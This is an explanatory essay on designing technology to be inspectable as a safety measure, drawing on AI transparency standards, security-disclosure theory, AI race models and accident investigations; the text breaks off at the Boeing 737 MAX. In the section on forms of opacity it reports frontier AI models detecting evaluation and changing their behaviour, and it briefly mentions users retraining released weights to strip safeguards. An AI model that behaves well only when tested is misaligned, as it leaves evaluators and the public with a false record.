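# Designing technology to be inspectable: transparency as a safety measure for AI and environmental risk

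## What it means to build technology that can be inspected

Transparency by design means building a technology so that people other than its maker can see how it works, what it does and what effects it has. Engineers and regulators have pursued the idea in aircraft, factories and cars, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI), in the hope that machines outsiders can inspect will do less harm. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle, according to *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes a standard for robots and other autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE was then drafting.

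People often mean different things by "transparency". *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes to define transparency by how well people without technical training can understand a system's inner workings, and explainability by whether at least experts can follow its reasons. The P7001 draft nearly reverses this, using transparency as the broad term, which includes experts, and explainability for the part of it that is accessible to non-experts. Either usage is workable, but a law or company pledge that uses either term without defining it doesn't commit anyone to very much.

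### One engine, four words

The software that controls a car engine helps show how the terms differ. It reads sensors and, many times a second, sets how much fuel to inject. In a diesel, it also runs the equipment that cleans the exhaust.

Disclosure means publishing information about a technology or giving it to an authority, whether by choice or because the law requires it. A carmaker does this when it prints an emissions figure in a brochure and files a description of the car's software with the authority that approves new models. The figure may well be true, but a buyer who reads it has no way to check.

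A car is inspectable if an outsider with suitable access can check what its software does and why. This depends on the car itself, not on its brochure, however detailed. The outsider might read the source code, record the commands sent to the injectors on an ordinary road, or put a probe in the tailpipe, though the probe alone would show only what came out and not the reason. Opacity is the lack of inspectability, and it can come from secrecy, complexity, or a system that behaves differently when someone is watching.

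An explanation is an account of why a machine did what it did, fitted to a particular listener. A dashboard message that the soot filter is full and needs ten minutes at motorway speed is a good explanation because it is accurate and the driver can use it. But the driver can't learn from it how the car treats its exhaust for the rest of the year.

The P7001 draft defines transparency, the broadest concept here, as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the recipient. Honesty is the difficult condition, because nobody can tell from the information alone whether it is honest. Disclosures and explanations therefore have to be backed by something that a person other than the maker can check. An audit is such a check, either of the system or of the company's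 claims about it.

### Where designers put it

Winfield and colleagues stress in the P7001 paper that engineers have to design transparency in. They can do so through the machine's internal structure, its logs, the operator's display, sensors on the output, or documents, and the choice affects how much an outsider has to take on trust.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) makes an early case for internal structure that can be inspected. It imagines a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The program isn't told the applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When someone submits ten equally qualified test applications, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of explicit questions, an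 auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas. If it is a neural network, finding the reason may be close to impossible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that AI programs that take on social functions should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. In their example, the ten test applications are enough to reveal the discrimination, but the auditor needs the internal structure to find its cause and know what to fix.

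A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the resulting rules. Each weight takes part in many different computations and seldom stands for anything a person could name, so someone who has the complete file of weights still cannot read off what the network will do. Interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model's internal parts represent and compute, have recovered some of that meaning, but the basic contrast with the decision tree remains.

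Logs are the second place, and the usual model for them is the aircraft flight recorder. Flight recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. At first they stored navigation data, the positions of control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the state of internal systems and the autopilot's settings. Recorders keep only recent data, typically 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's event recorder, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

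In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an "ethical black box". They chose the word "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy robots among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The box records what the sensors detected, the commands sent to each motor, what the motor actually did, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each record includes the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation. When the memory is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest.

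A robot could comply with the draft while storing little more than the time, because the field for a decision and its reason is optional, and so is every sensor and motor field. Each record carries a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental corruption but would not stop someone from editing a record and recalculating the sum. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that a robot that reads its own recorder breaks the one-way rule. These are gaps in a first draft released for comment, and later drafts could close them. They do suggest that knowing a robot has a black box is not enough to tell whether an investigator will find what she needs.

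The operator's display gives people information about a system while they can still act on it. It is often just a warning light, and in a chatbot it may be only a label. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) lists as examples of interface signals the words "AI Assistant" in a chat window and a recorded preamble that tells callers they are speaking with an automated system. The paper distinguishes these from disclosure by the model itself, in which the system states that it is an AI when a user asks.

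Sensors can measure a machine's output without access to its interior. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes how, after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, residents with cheap sensors quickly made accurate maps of radiation levels near the site, in finer detail than the government's models. They didn't need anything from the plant's operator, and this independence is a major advantage of measuring outputs. Designers can make such measurements easier with simple features, such as an accessible sampling port in a chimney. Measuring outputs works best when the harm is a physical quantity that someone knows how to measure.

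Documents come last because they give the least direct view of the machine. The fuel-economy label that US agencies adopted for new cars in 2011 is a careful example. It presents the same information in several forms, compares the car with others, and adds environmental effects that older labels left out. The AI counterparts are the model card, a short description of a model and its limits, and the datasheet, which records where a set of training data came from. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking. It also notes that even a complete card would describe a system at only one moment, while the system keeps changing. Documents are cheap to produce and easy to compare, but their value is limited by what somebody measured before writing them.

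### Who is supposed to see what

A design that satisfies one audience can be useless to another. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) therefore recommends that designers identify who needs to understand a system before choosing a technical method. The P7001 draft takes this approach. It names five groups, gives each a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and defines each level as a property that a system can be shown to have or lack.

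Operators and everyday users need to be able to predict what the machine will do. The P7001 paper gives the example of a care robot whose owner can ask what it would do if she fell down. Members of the general public may never have chosen to deal with the machine, so the lowest level for bystanders requires it to identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction. Regulators who certify safety need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they also need the source code and the origin of the training data. Accident investigators need a timeline of events and, if possible, of the machine's internal decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses, the fifth group, draw on the information available to the other four. IEEE later ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

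This scheme has no separate group for outside researchers, the academics and campaigners who have no official role and are not investigating an accident. Their needs differ from the regulator's mainly because they cannot compel anyone to cooperate. They need to be able to get the product and run it under conditions they choose, not ones the maker has chosen.

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 about how well current transparency practices serve them. The sample included 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products on it, and 56 who make or advise on policy. Among builders, 53% said these practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of users. The groups wanted similar things, above all accuracy and privacy, so unusual demands among users are unlikely to explain the gap. The results are consistent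 with the simpler explanation that builders make transparency tools for people like themselves. They call for some caution, however, because the researchers recruited most users and builders through an online survey platform and most policymakers through their own contacts. The survey also recorded which features people believed were available, which may differ from what the products contained.

### Why a system can be hard to see into

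In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the nature of machine learning at scale, whose workings even experts may not understand. She separated them because they need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy and education can reduce ignorance, but neither helps with a set of weights that no one knows how to read.

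*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) extends Burrell's list to the institutions that oversee AI. Rost examined six oversight arrangements and identified a form of opacity in each. Proprietary opacity is the same as Burrell's secrecy. His example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess it if trade-secret law did not prevent them. Complexity opacity arises from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, and its staff can review any one of them but struggle to review them all. Regulatory opacity arises between a law and its application, as when European standards bodies convert a word like "fairness" in the EU's AI Act into technical specifications and lose some of its meaning. Epistemic opacity means that no adequate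 method of checking exists. Nobody can count an AI model's capabilities the way nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, and a test can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that one is absent.

Rost's last two forms of opacity are the most troubling for anyone who hopes to make technology safe by opening it to inspection. In adversarial opacity, the system detects that it is being evaluated and changes its output, so evaluators see behaviour that the public will not. Rost cites detection rates close to 80% for frontier models, and argues that even full access to the weights and training records may not let an evaluator predict how such a model will act in use. In self-referential opacity, the company that needs oversight also writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. His example is the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI developers. The problem there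 is more the lack of an overseer outside the company than a failure to get information to one.

Rost argues that these two differ from the rest because the party under scrutiny can respond to it. He orders all six by how far the AI outstrips its overseers, with ordinary secrecy at the low end. He rightly offers this ordering as a hypothesis, since he devised the framework and assigned all the ratings himself. Voluntary commitments, the arrangement with the most strain in his table, also combine the most capable systems with the weakest institution, so the six cases are not enough to tell which of the two causes the strain. Rost places epistemic opacity among the forms that better arrangements can relieve, but in his summary table he answers "no" to whether disclosure is enough for it.

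A simple system with adversarial opacity would count against the ordering by Rost's own test. Engine software that cheated emissions tests looks much like such a system, although it falls outside his sample and its programmers designed the deception. The example fits better with his narrower claim, near the end of the paper, that the dividing line depends on how a system responds to oversight and not on its raw ability. Disclosure should then still work for governing a powerful program that predicts how proteins fold, but work poorly for a moderately capable one that reacts to being tested.

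### The four links

The best-known explanation of how being able to inspect a technology is supposed to make people safer comes from research on disclosure laws. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen policies, in the United States and internationally, that require organisations to publish information for a specific purpose. It found that the information people received was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to them. The policies that worked completed an "action cycle". In a later summary by Weil and colleagues, consumers must notice the new information, understand it and change their choices because of it; the company must then notice those changes and respond by reducing the risk. The US law requiring calorie counts on menus, for instance, was meant to influence restaurants as well as diners.

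When applied to technology in general rather than consumer labels, the cycle has four links. A true record of what the machine does has to exist, and someone has to be able to get it, understand it, and be in a position to act on it. Truth needs its own link because a machine, unlike a menu, can produce a false record by itself.

The kinds of opacity should be kept distinct because they break the chain at different points. Trade secrecy breaks only the second link, public access to the record, so forcing publication can be enough. Lack of expertise breaks the third, the ability to understand the record, as does a neural network that nobody can read. A system that behaves well only when tested breaks the first link by making the record false, and every later step then passes on the falsehood. When a company is the sole judge of its own conduct, outsiders have no power to act even if the record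 is true, public and clear.

Disclosure can change a company's behavior before anyone outside responds to it. Weil and colleagues report that when the law required chemical companies to disclose their toxic pollution, some began to cut it before the press or the public had reacted. Their managers presumably expected that someone would read the figures and cause trouble for them, but that expectation gives companies a reason to act only as long as it is believable.

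## Theories of when openness lowers risk and when it raises it

A company that expects outsiders to read its records has a reason to behave better. But the same records may reach someone who wants to break into the company's systems or build dangerous copies of them. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about which effect is larger. Computer security specialists later took up the question, and safety engineers and AI researchers have since added their own theories.

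### Open design

Auguste Kerckhoffs advised in 1883 that anyone who relies on a military cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works. Security then rests on the key, a short secret that an army can change overnight if it leaks, whereas replacing a whole cipher system takes far longer. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the same advice to computers as "open design", the principle that a protection mechanism must not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. They also wanted mechanisms to be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

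In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) gives the example of RSA, an encryption system widely used on the internet. Its mathematics is entirely public, while each user's private key stays secret. Cryptographers had come to trust RSA largely because so many people had tried to break it and failed.

Kerckhoffs's advice is to plan for a secret getting out, which doesn't imply that publishing a design makes it stronger. It does so only if outsiders study the design and their findings help defenders more than attackers. Open-source programmers, who publish their source code for anyone to read, generally believe that such findings help defenders more.

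### Why opening the code might make no difference

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson tested that belief with a statistical model of how software improves. He had first presented the result in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

The model is based on the fact that testers find the most obvious bugs first. Suppose a program has many bugs, and the probability that bug i survives t random tests is e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ measures how easily a test triggers it. After long testing and repair, the chance that the next test causes a failure is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. A program needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

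Suppose that the maker closes the source code, and that this makes every bug λ times harder to find. Defenders who run t tests get only t/λ tests' worth of repairs, so more bugs remain, and the program's failure rate under full inspection would be λK/t. The attacker can't see the code either, so each attempt is only 1/λ as effective. The two factors cancel, which leaves the attacker with a chance of K/t per attempt, the same as with open code. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, but the result is the same for any value of λ.

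Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. He compared his theorem to one in economics, which shows that under ideal conditions every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money. Yet governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Both theorems are useful mainly because they identify the conditions that matter.

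Delay in fixing bugs is probably the most important departure from the ideal. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing repairs, often sensibly, because an update can stop a critical system from working. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used published flaws for which a repair already existed. The delay helps attackers, and it may now help them more. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, argues that working backwards from a published repair to the flaw once took time and skill, but now takes little more than curiosity, a public code repository and a language model. This is a practitioner's judgement and not a measurement, but if it is right, open-source projects are the worst affected, because their repairs are public by design.

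Makers have less incentive to fix a flaw while it stays secret. Anderson and his colleagues often found that companies kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One company spent the whole grace period his team had given it arguing about which department was to blame. This supports telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period, because without the threat of publication the maker may never fix the flaw.

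Testers also differ in how hard they try. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by the maker were often much worse at finding flaws than competitors, or research students hoping to make a name for themselves. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. An audit by a contractor who wants to be hired again is a poor substitute for such testers, and giving independent outsiders access is one way to get them.

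Bugs aren't always independent, either. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A bank might say that obscurity had protected it for two decades, though the flaws had been there throughout and all came to light at about the same time once someone looked. In 2003 Citibank went to court to stop Anderson and two colleagues from reporting flaws in cash-machine systems. They published in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

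Finally, attackers have an advantage when flaws are numerous and individually rare. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, which gives only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, concluded that publishing and repairing such flaws may do net harm, because repaired copies are hardly any safer and unrepaired ones become very easy to attack. Other security economists argued at the time for faster disclosure or greater liability for the maker.

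Anderson's own evidence on whether openness lowers or raises risk is thin. He noted that Windows and the open-source system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have been much better tested. He inferred that better code or more effective testing was compensating for GNU/Linux's smaller number of users. But the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look for them, so the comparison is weak evidence. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully, as showed by the backdoor discovered in the open-source compression tool xz in 2024.

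### Which secrets are worth keeping

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four combinations, which he named after typical examples:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

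An army can identify its own soldiers and order them to change a defence, so it gains little from making the defence public. The maker of an email program used by millions of people cannot order its users to repair a flaw, and it cannot tell them all how to do so without also telling attackers. Secrecy therefore hinders these defenders more than it hinders an army, and protects them less.

Secrecy also becomes less effective with use. In an example from Swire's 2001 draft, a pit covered with leaves may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the second if the first survived to tell his friends where it was. A hidden defence therefore works best when attacks are rare, when attackers learn little from each attempt and when they can't share what they learn. Computer systems usually meet none of these conditions. The US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its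 computers at the time, and attackers lost almost nothing when an attempt failed.

Hidden cameras are different because recording someone doesn't reveal the camera. Swire concluded that surveillance can often stay secret even where other defences should be open. This matters for inspecting technology, where the inspector is the defender and a dishonest maker is the attacker. A carmaker that knows the exact speeds and temperatures of an official emissions test can write software that recognises them. An inspector may reasonably want to see all the engine software while keeping the time and conditions of the next road test secret.

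Some of Swire's critics, including David Byrden (2004) in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that supporters of disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything. That is true, and Swire himself had assumed that passwords and keys would stay secret. It is harder to decide whether to disclose information such as telephone companies' reports of large network outages. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep these reports secret because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, replied that secrecy usually contributes only a false sense of security.

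Swire's draft gives a reason to be sceptical of such requests. Government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, because no competitors push them towards openness. Companies may also want secrecy to protect a commercial advantage, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes from security. Someone who hears that a record is too dangerous to publish should therefore ask which attacker it would help and what that attacker would learn from it.

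### Feedback to someone who can act

Most industrial accidents involve no attacker. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of such accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. As Paris and Rismani (2025) summarise the approach in *When Openness Fails*, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, on constraints such as a required braking distance, and on feedback such as a dashboard alert.

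A controller, which may be a driver, a computer or a regulator, acts on its picture of the state of the process, and feedback corrects that picture. If the feedback is missing, late or false, the controller can do the wrong thing even though every component works as designed. In this theory, a pollution sensor makes a factory safer only if its readings reach someone with the time and authority to change what the factory does. This requirement is the engineering version of the fourth link, the ability to act.

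The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about adding instruments. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly coupled, that small failures will sometimes combine in ways no operator could foresee. Safety devices can add to the complexity that causes these accidents. A new indicator can itself fail or give a false reading, and in an emergency it gives the operator another signal to interpret while others are sounding.

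Leveson and Perrow disagree about how much good design can achieve. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no amount of instrumentation would make them acceptable. But the two need not disagree about a particular instrument. Under Leveson's theory, an alarm that nobody can use has no safety value, and Perrow's objection is weaker against an instrument that does not interrupt the operator, such as the one-way black box for robots. A warning that does interrupt her is justified only if it changes what she does.

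People may also receive feedback about a system but lose the ability to act on that feedback. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review of AI decisions fails when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They add that repeated satisfactory use can lead people to rely on a system more than they should, while serious errors are too rare to correct the habit. The paper is a perspective article and does not estimate how often this happens. Leveson's theory would predict this problem, in which the controller's picture of the machine slowly becomes too favourable.

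Paris and Rismani apply system safety to openness in AI. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it allows, such as modifying the model, and from the effects its makers want, such as autonomy for users. They imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community, in the hope that local developers and schools will adapt it. The release would satisfy most checklists for openness but could still fail if the speakers can't afford the computing power, don't know that "open source" means they may change the model, or lack the staff to maintain it after the first year. If someone else owns the training data, the speakers may also be unable to remove their own material from it.

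The example is fictional, and it concerns whether openness gives people autonomy, not whether it prevents accidents. Paris and Rismani use the methods of system safety to find out why openness fails, but they don't show that openness makes a system safe. Their method still applies well to safety. Someone assessing a safety disclosure can ask who is supposed to receive it, what they are supposed to do with it, and what might stop them.

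### What a firm risks by hiding a fault

When a firm would rather hide a fault than fix it, openness works mainly as a deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm gains 1 unit by hiding the fault and pays a penalty F if outsiders detect the fault and act on it, which happens with probability p. If the firm cares only about its expected profit and keeps the gain even when it is caught, hiding the fault is profitable on average whenever 1 is greater than p × F. To deter the firm, F has to exceed 1/p, so the penalty must be larger when outsiders are less likely to detect the fault or act on it.

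Let p be the product of the probabilities of the four links: record, access, understanding and action. If each is 0.9, p is about 0.66 and F must exceed about 1.5, which a court could easily impose. But if record and access stay at 0.9, while the person who obtains the record has only a 0.5 chance of understanding it and a 0.12 chance of being able to act on it, p falls to about 0.049 and F must exceed about 21.

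It usually makes sense to work on the weakest link. Doubling the chance of action from 0.12 to 0.24 would halve the necessary penalty, to about 10. Raising the chance that a true record exists from 0.9 to 1 would lower it only to about 18.5. Larger fines can't always make up for weak links, because a firm can't lose more than it has.

Multiplying the four numbers assumes that the links are independent, so that outsiders are no more likely to understand a record they can obtain than one they can't. The links may well fail together, since a firm that falsifies its records may also fill them with jargon. This hardly matters when every link is strong. With four probabilities of 0.9, p has to be between 0.6 and 0.9 however the links are related, so the necessary penalty is between about 1.1 and 1.7. With the weaker set, p could be anywhere from zero, where no penalty would work, to 0.12, where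 the necessary penalty would be a little over 8.

### Information that is dangerous to release

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "information hazard" as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a virus more contagious are a clear example, because someone could start misusing them at once, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. This is the military case in Swire's table, and publishing the instructions would be a mistake even if they were entirely true and easy to understand.

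Whether to publish the weights of an AI model is more contested. Outside researchers who have the weights can run any test they like without asking the developer. But people can't read weights as they read source code, so publication doesn't bring in the many readers that the open-source argument depends on. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Anderson's equivalence requires that the maker fix each fault as soon as someone finds it. Nobody can ensure that for published weights, because the developer can't recall the old copies after releasing a better version. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. It should rule out publication for a model that would give real help to someone planning mass murder, but it's close to irrelevant for one that sorts photographs of birds.

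People who favour publication often worry about a different harm, which is that a few companies or people will control AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who holds that proprietary AI will soon control much of what people read and is more dangerous in the short term than any misuse of open systems. Krakovna (2016) reports in *Clopen AI* that many people fear a small group will gain the power to build human-level AI and decide its values. Neither source uses evidence to compare this danger with misuse, and it's hard to see what evidence would settle which is worse.

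Safety inspection alone often doesn't require public release. A developer can give auditors full access to a model on its own premises and keep the weights from everyone else. This provides many of the benefits of inspection without making the model available to criminals. It doesn't reduce the concentration of power, however, and if the developer chooses the auditors, outsiders have to trust its choice.

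### Racing against rivals whose strength is known

Disclosure can also make companies themselves behave more dangerously. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

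In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams and ranges from 0 to 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

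Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e). If this exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

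If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more care. If everyone's capability is public, safety depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win if overtaking is worth no more to it than (1 − e)s, the value it gets from the leader's win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken, which makes close races more dangerous.

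Putting two sets of values into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only their own | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Everybody's | 5/12 | 2/3 |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high and capability matters a lot, making every team's capability public raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 5/12. But when enmity is lower and capability matters less, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Going from two teams to five also raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 0.6 when e = 1, µ = 2 and teams have no information.

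These results depend on strong assumptions. The first team to finish takes everything, and only its precautions affect the risk. Giving up a unit of safety helps a team in the race exactly as much as gaining a unit of capability. All teams are equally hostile to one another, and no regulator can stop or punish any of them. The pressure to skimp on safety would be weaker if finishing second were still profitable, or if careful engineering made a team faster.

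The complete ignorance assumed in the model is also rare in practice. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state in 2013, when nobody knew how difficult the problem was. Developers now routinely publish their AI models' scores on shared tests, so the remaining choice is mostly between private and public knowledge of capability. Which of these is safer in the model depends on e and µ, and nobody has measured either.

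Most importantly, the model makes capabilities public. It doesn't include rivals or inspectors checking one another's precautions, so its results don't count against allowing such checks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. An agreement on precautions would be far easier to keep if each side could inspect the other's precautions.

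### Openness about what

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as a set of separate choices about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each a matter of degree. At the extreme, a laboratory could let outsiders listen in on its management meetings through webcams and microphones.

He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, because more people can use existing techniques at low cost. The longer-term effect on progress is less clear. Companies invest less in research if competitors can copy the results for free, but researchers also waste less effort duplicating one another's work, and talented ones prefer employers who let them publish. He thinks faster progress would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term, despite risks such as military use and accidents in complex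 automated systems.

Bostrom is concerned about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could then keep competitors close together. A leader with a large advantage can, without losing its lead, use a safety method that takes six months or makes its system a little worse, but a leader with rivals just behind may lose the race by using it. The size of the lead corresponds to the gap Δ in the race model. Bostrom weighs this risk against the possibility that openness would stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, and he allows that the balance may depend on how much importance one gives to future generations compared with people alive today.

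He is more confident about openness on safety measures and goals, which he thinks is plausibly good on either view. He favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is an attractive idea, but safety and capability are hard to separate in practice. Precautions that are adequate for a weak system may be reckless for a strong one, so a supervisor can't judge them without knowing what the system can do. Someone outside the company therefore has to see that information. If the race model is even roughly right, it would often be better for that person not to work for a competitor.

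## What investigators found after five failures

Accident investigators follow the four links (record, access, understanding and action) backwards from the harm, looking for the point at which somebody could have seen it coming and stopped it. The chain broke at different links in the five failures described here, and in most of them at more than one.

### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked cooling water for more than two hours, and its core was badly damaged. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find out why. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) traced the leak to a relief valve that opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal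 to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water, but the operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they had been trained to worry about the system filling up completely. The commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

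The first link was missing here because no instrument in the control room showed the valve's true position. The President's Commission found that the plant had added the light as a fix after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light may have been worse than none, since the operators trusted it and paid too little attention to other readings that pointed to a leak.

Those other readings were hard to interpret. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Two lights correctly showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and the commission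 could not establish why the operator had missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves.

Better information also existed outside the plant. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and no serious harm followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised similar concerns more than a year before the accident. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the warning on to the companies that ran the plants, so the second link, access, had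 failed well before the accident began.

The investigators were luckier than the operators because Babcock & Wilcox had installed a temporary data recorder when the plant started up and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have a recorder, but this one preserved a lot of useful information.

After the accident, the NRC required reactors to show the position of their relief and safety valves in the control room, a change listed in its *Task II.D*. The rule's title in the NRC's *References and Guidance* includes the words "direct indication", which the old light had failed to provide. Acoustic sensors are one way to provide it. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, attached them to six common types of valve and opened the valves under simulated plant conditions. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports that an open valve was between 100 and 1,000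 times louder than a closed one, depending on the type. Because the sensors respond to escaping steam, they will detect a leak even when a valve has failed to close on command.

The requirement may have been too broad. The BWR Owners' Group argued in *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) that the separate indicators had not brought the expected safety benefits in boiling-water reactors, a different type from the one at Three Mile Island. The group represents companies that would save money if the NRC dropped the rule, so its judgement deserves somewhat less weight. But it is quite possible that a signal that would have saved one kind of reactor adds little to another.

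### A function left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward, so they tend to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

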